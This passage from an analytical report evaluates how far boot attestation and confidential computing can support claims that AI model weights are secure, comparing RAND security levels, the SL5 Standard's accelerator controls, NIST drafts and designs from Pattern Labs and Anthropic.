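Current servers don't meet the condition on physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs lacked protection against them, and TEE.fail has since shown that CPUs lack it too. Guards and alarms around the servers might be a reasonable substitute, but the TEE itself still wouldn't meet the condition.

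RAND's condition on keys is stricter than ordinary key release. When a KMS releases a key, the key existed before the TEE started, and anyone who can change the KMS policy can have it released elsewhere. If the only copy of the key were inside the TEE, taking over the KMS would not give an attacker the key. However, a TEE that lost its key in a restart could no longer decrypt its copy of the weights, so the owner would have to supply them again from another protected copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss running the KMS inside the TEE, which would come closer to RAND's condition.

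Attestation helps most with the condition on code, but it covers only part of that condition. A clean attestation can show that the TEE started with a particular signed image. An auditor has to establish that the image is written to output only the model's responses. If the auditor misses an exploitable flaw, an attacker may be able to make the image output other data by sending it a malformed request.

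These three conditions are probably the most useful published test for a vendor's claim that confidential computing makes a model secure. A vendor whose GPUs are in confidential mode and have clean attestations could still fail two of the three.

### Why one strong measure is not enough

RAND states that extra investment against one category of attack "does not compensate for gaps in securing against another". Its example of a well-defended category is running unauthorised code, the category measured boot addresses. The gaps it mentions are physical access and human intelligence, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee.

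A company that uses confidential computing but lets researchers make their own copies of the weights has an SL4 measure without meeting SL3, which restricts the weights to a few centrally managed locations. RAND stresses that its levels are a rough guide to which measures should stop which attackers, not a standard. A company can reach the same protection in another way. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that a claim that servers are SL4 is a judgement that needs to be justified.

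That judgement is least certain for the highest security levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but on SL4 and SL5 some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's definitions also become more cautious, from an SL3 system that "can likely thwart" its attackers to an SL5 system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers.

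In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It recommended developing, among other devices, a *hardware security module* for AI. An ordinary module holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request without ever releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, so an attacker who took over the surrounding server would have no command that returns the weights. That server's boot state would therefore matter much less than an ordinary node's.

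### The SL5 Standard's controls

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that engineers can build to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A web edition they updated on 4 June 2026 is still labelled version 0.1 and has 43 controls.

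The standard is an *overlay* on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The overlay keeps NIST's wording for each control and adds instructions for AI systems. Most of the instructions on attestation concern accelerators, meaning GPUs and other AI chips, inside a *Weight Enclave*. This is an isolated network in a single building, for machines that need direct access to the weights. Six controls cover an accelerator from its firmware to its daily work:

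1. The accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and checks the signature with keys built into the chip. Even someone with full control of the host can't install anything else (SI-7(10)).
2. When the accelerator starts, it verifies its firmware from a hardware root of trust and stores the measurements (SI-7(9)).
3. Before anyone sends it sensitive data, the accelerator proves its identity and signs its boot measurements. Accelerators that work together authenticate each other without relying on the host (IA-3).
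4. Only software on an approved list may run in the enclave. Engineers must test and sign all code before deploying it, and can't write and run code there interactively (CM-7(5)).
5. The accelerator checks that code is signed before executing it, including the small programs that carry out the model's calculations (SI-7(15)).
6. The accelerator's hardware blocks the host from any of its memory that holds sensitive data, and the host can't override this (SC-49).

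Boot attestation provides evidence for SI-7(9) and IA-3. It also partly supports SI-7(10), because an accelerator with the wrong firmware would report the wrong measurements. The other three controls are about what the accelerator and the enclave do after they start.

A node's boot attestation usually describes the host's firmware, bootloader and kernel. For host boot integrity, Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer operators to existing government rules. They concentrate on keeping the accelerator safe even if an attacker controls the host. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts them. It must cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring that access.

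If node B had accelerators of this kind, the attacker who became root at 10:00 would find only ciphertext in main memory, and the weights' security would depend little on the host's clean attestation at 11:00. The attacker could still try to combine signed programs in an order that sends out the weights, which is why the guidance on SI-7(15) also requires protection against such combinations. If that protection failed, the physical cap on outgoing data would still apply.

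### "Booted" and "running"

Thiergart and colleagues describe the same measurements in two ways. In the guidance on SI-7(9), the measurements let a remote party verify that the accelerator "booted with authorized firmware". In the guidance on IA-3, attestation shows that it is "running authorized firmware".

For an accelerator's firmware, the difference between what was measured at boot and what is running now is fairly small. The firmware is a limited program that rejects unsigned replacements, and whoever sends it data would normally check the attestation first. The difference is much larger for a Linux kernel and an inference server that have been handling strangers' requests for three months. IA-3 describes accelerator firmware, so citing it to show that a whole node is running approved software applies it to a far more exposed system.

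The catalogue entry for CM-7(5) is similarly ambiguous, because NIST allows an operator to verify approved software either before it executes or at system start-up. An operator who verifies only at start-up gets the same kind of snapshot that a boot attestation provides. On accelerators, SI-7(15) requires a signature check before execution. An operator should also choose to verify programs on the host's main processor before they execute, even though CM-7(5) doesn't require it, because those programs handle the requests that attackers send.

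The guidance on SI-7(15) ends by requiring "continuous attestation verification with tamper-evident logging". This is the clearest sign that Thiergart and colleagues don't consider one check at start-up sufficient. But the draft doesn't specify how often to attest or what to measure each time. An operator could request the same boot measurements every minute and claim to comply, even though a runtime compromise wouldn't change them. To be useful against an intruder, repeated attestation would have to measure something that can change after boot, such as the programs now loaded or the order in which the accelerator has run them.

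The tamper-evident log is valuable even if it records only boot measurements. If investigators later discover a flaw in a firmware version, they can work out which accelerators booted with it and when, and an intruder can't delete those entries without being detected.

Much of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Blackwell GPUs, for example, still depend on the main processor for their isolation. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their 2028–2029 target, and whether controls on the order in which programs run are practical for training, serving and studying models. No operator can therefore use a clean attestation today to show that it meets the SL5 Standard.

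### Secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes reaching SL5 with data centers designed only to run trained models, with minimal features, instead of waiting for new accelerators. RAND says these can be built today with proven technologies, which seems to contradict its 2024 view that SL5 was out of reach.

In 2024 RAND was pessimistic about defending internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf products. The new centres differ mostly in having limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Because of these limits, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

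The design has three main protections:

- *Partitioning* divides the centre into separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others.
- *Data diodes* are links that physically carry data in only one direction. An optical version has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can make it work backwards.
- *Formal methods* provide mathematical proofs about critical components, including the protocols by which the parts exchange data.

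A data diode on the incoming link stops an attacker from extracting anything through it, however badly the machine behind it is compromised. But a model that answers questions also needs an outgoing link, and a diode there would let out stolen weights as well as answers. The outgoing link therefore needs some other control, such as a limit on data volume or a check on what passes through.

Attestation works well in a supporting role in such a centre. Because the software is fixed, the verifier needs only a short, stable list of reference values, which makes it much easier to decide what is known-good. But the diodes protect better against an attacker who breaks in after start-up, because they work just as well if the quote is wrong.

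### NIST's overlays and drafts

NIST is developing its own overlays for AI, but as of 20 October 2026 it had not finished one for the companies that build the largest models (*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*). The project was called COSAiS until an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses and includes model weights among the components to protect.

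The most recent document it lists is an annotated outline from January 2026, which covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (NIST, 2026). The planned overlay for AI developers is more relevant to weight theft. NIST says this overlay would link the controls in SP 800-53 to existing guidance on secure AI development and on the misuse of powerful models.

Until then, operators have the general catalogue. Its entry on boot integrity, SI-7(9), concerns "starting system components in known, trustworthy states", and each organisation chooses which components to cover. A company could apply it to its servers' main processors but not to the GPUs and network cards, so an auditor should ask any company that has implemented SI-7(9) for the list of components.

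Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, examine threats to the computers in AI data centres and conclude that established standards for securing such centres don't yet exist. They treat firmware attacks as among the most serious threats. An attacker who takes over a server's management controller can change its firmware, and malicious firmware can survive a new operating system and even a new disk.

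Boot attestation is well suited to finding such firmware if the measurements cover it. Guo and Tomlinson therefore recommend a hardware root of trust against attacks on firmware. They recommend a separate technology, confidential computing, to protect data in use. They also recommend *zero trust*, an approach that assumes break-ins will happen and continuously checks every user, device and request. Most of these measures would be unnecessary if a clean boot could establish that the weights were safe at runtime.

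Their claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model "even if one component is compromised" goes too far. It is plausible if the component is a web server that has to request access to the weights. But an attacker who compromises the inference server doesn't need to request access, because that server already has the weights in memory.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) describes a working example of key release. An encrypted AI model for health data runs in a confidential virtual machine, which gets the decryption key only after a successful attestation. According to the paper, the risk of unauthorised access falls significantly "when the platform is patched and its configuration is verified through attestation", so the benefit depends on patching as well as attestation.

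A less careful passage elsewhere in the draft states that attestation lets an organisation verify that the code *running* in the TEE matches its expected measurements and that nobody has modified it in unexpected ways. This is reasonable at the moment of key release, just after the virtual machine starts, but the same launch measurements would not support the claim a month later.

### Designs and commitments from AI companies

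Besides technical designs, AI companies publish security policies, which RAND describes as matching a model's capabilities and risks to safety requirements that the company commits to meet. Attestation can be one of the measures a company uses to meet a commitment like Anthropic's 2025 security standard, but a company can have clean attestations from every node and still break its commitment if a thief uses an employee's account to copy the weights.

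The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a design for confidential inference, not a commitment to run any particular model that way. It treats attestation of the workload and hardware isolation of the processor and memory as separate guarantees that a service provider must supply. Both are necessary because proof of which program is in a TEE would provide little security if the host could read the TEE's memory.

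Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) goes further in its announcement of that paper, stating that attestation lets the parties confirm that the workload keeps confidential data safe and "does not copy, duplicate or leak it outside". Attestation alone can't confirm this because it only identifies the program, and the parties still have to judge whether that program could leak anything. Irregular is more accurate when it says in the same announcement that confidential computing can serve as "part of a security system" for weights.

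A company can support a framework, or even help write it, without committing to meet it. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, but add that being named does not imply endorsement of the whole document. The task force aims for AI companies to be *able* to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

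The table shows how far a clean attestation can support a specific claim about a node under each framework or design. The entries apply when the quote is genuine and its measurements cover the relevant component.

| Framework or design | Boot requirement | Runtime requirement | What a clean attestation may be cited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 | Devices with a root of trust | Basic access control, logs and antivirus software | The machine started approved software, which is more than SL1 requires |
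| RAND, SL3 | As SL1 | Gold-image comparison, searches for intruders, fast updates | The node started a patched kernel |
| RAND, SL4 | As SL1, plus automatic checks before a device joins the network | Confidential computing under three conditions, hardware limits on output | The TEE started the prespecified, signed code |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 Standard | Signed firmware, verified and measured boot of accelerators | Signed code only, memory closed to the host, continuous attestation, physical cap on output | A genuine accelerator booted authorised firmware |
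| RAND, secure inference data centres | Fixed software | Partitioning, data diodes, formally verified protocols | A machine started the fixed version |
| NIST, AI overlays | No final text | No final text | Nothing specific to AI yet; in the general catalogue, boot integrity of the chosen components |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Hardware root of trust | Confidential computing, zero trust, monitoring | No unapproved firmware or boot software at start-up |
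| Bartock and colleagues | Attested TEE before key release | Memory isolation on a patched platform | The key went to a TEE with the expected configuration |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Attested TEE before key release | Hardware isolation, a minimal and inspected image | The key went to a TEE that started the approved program |
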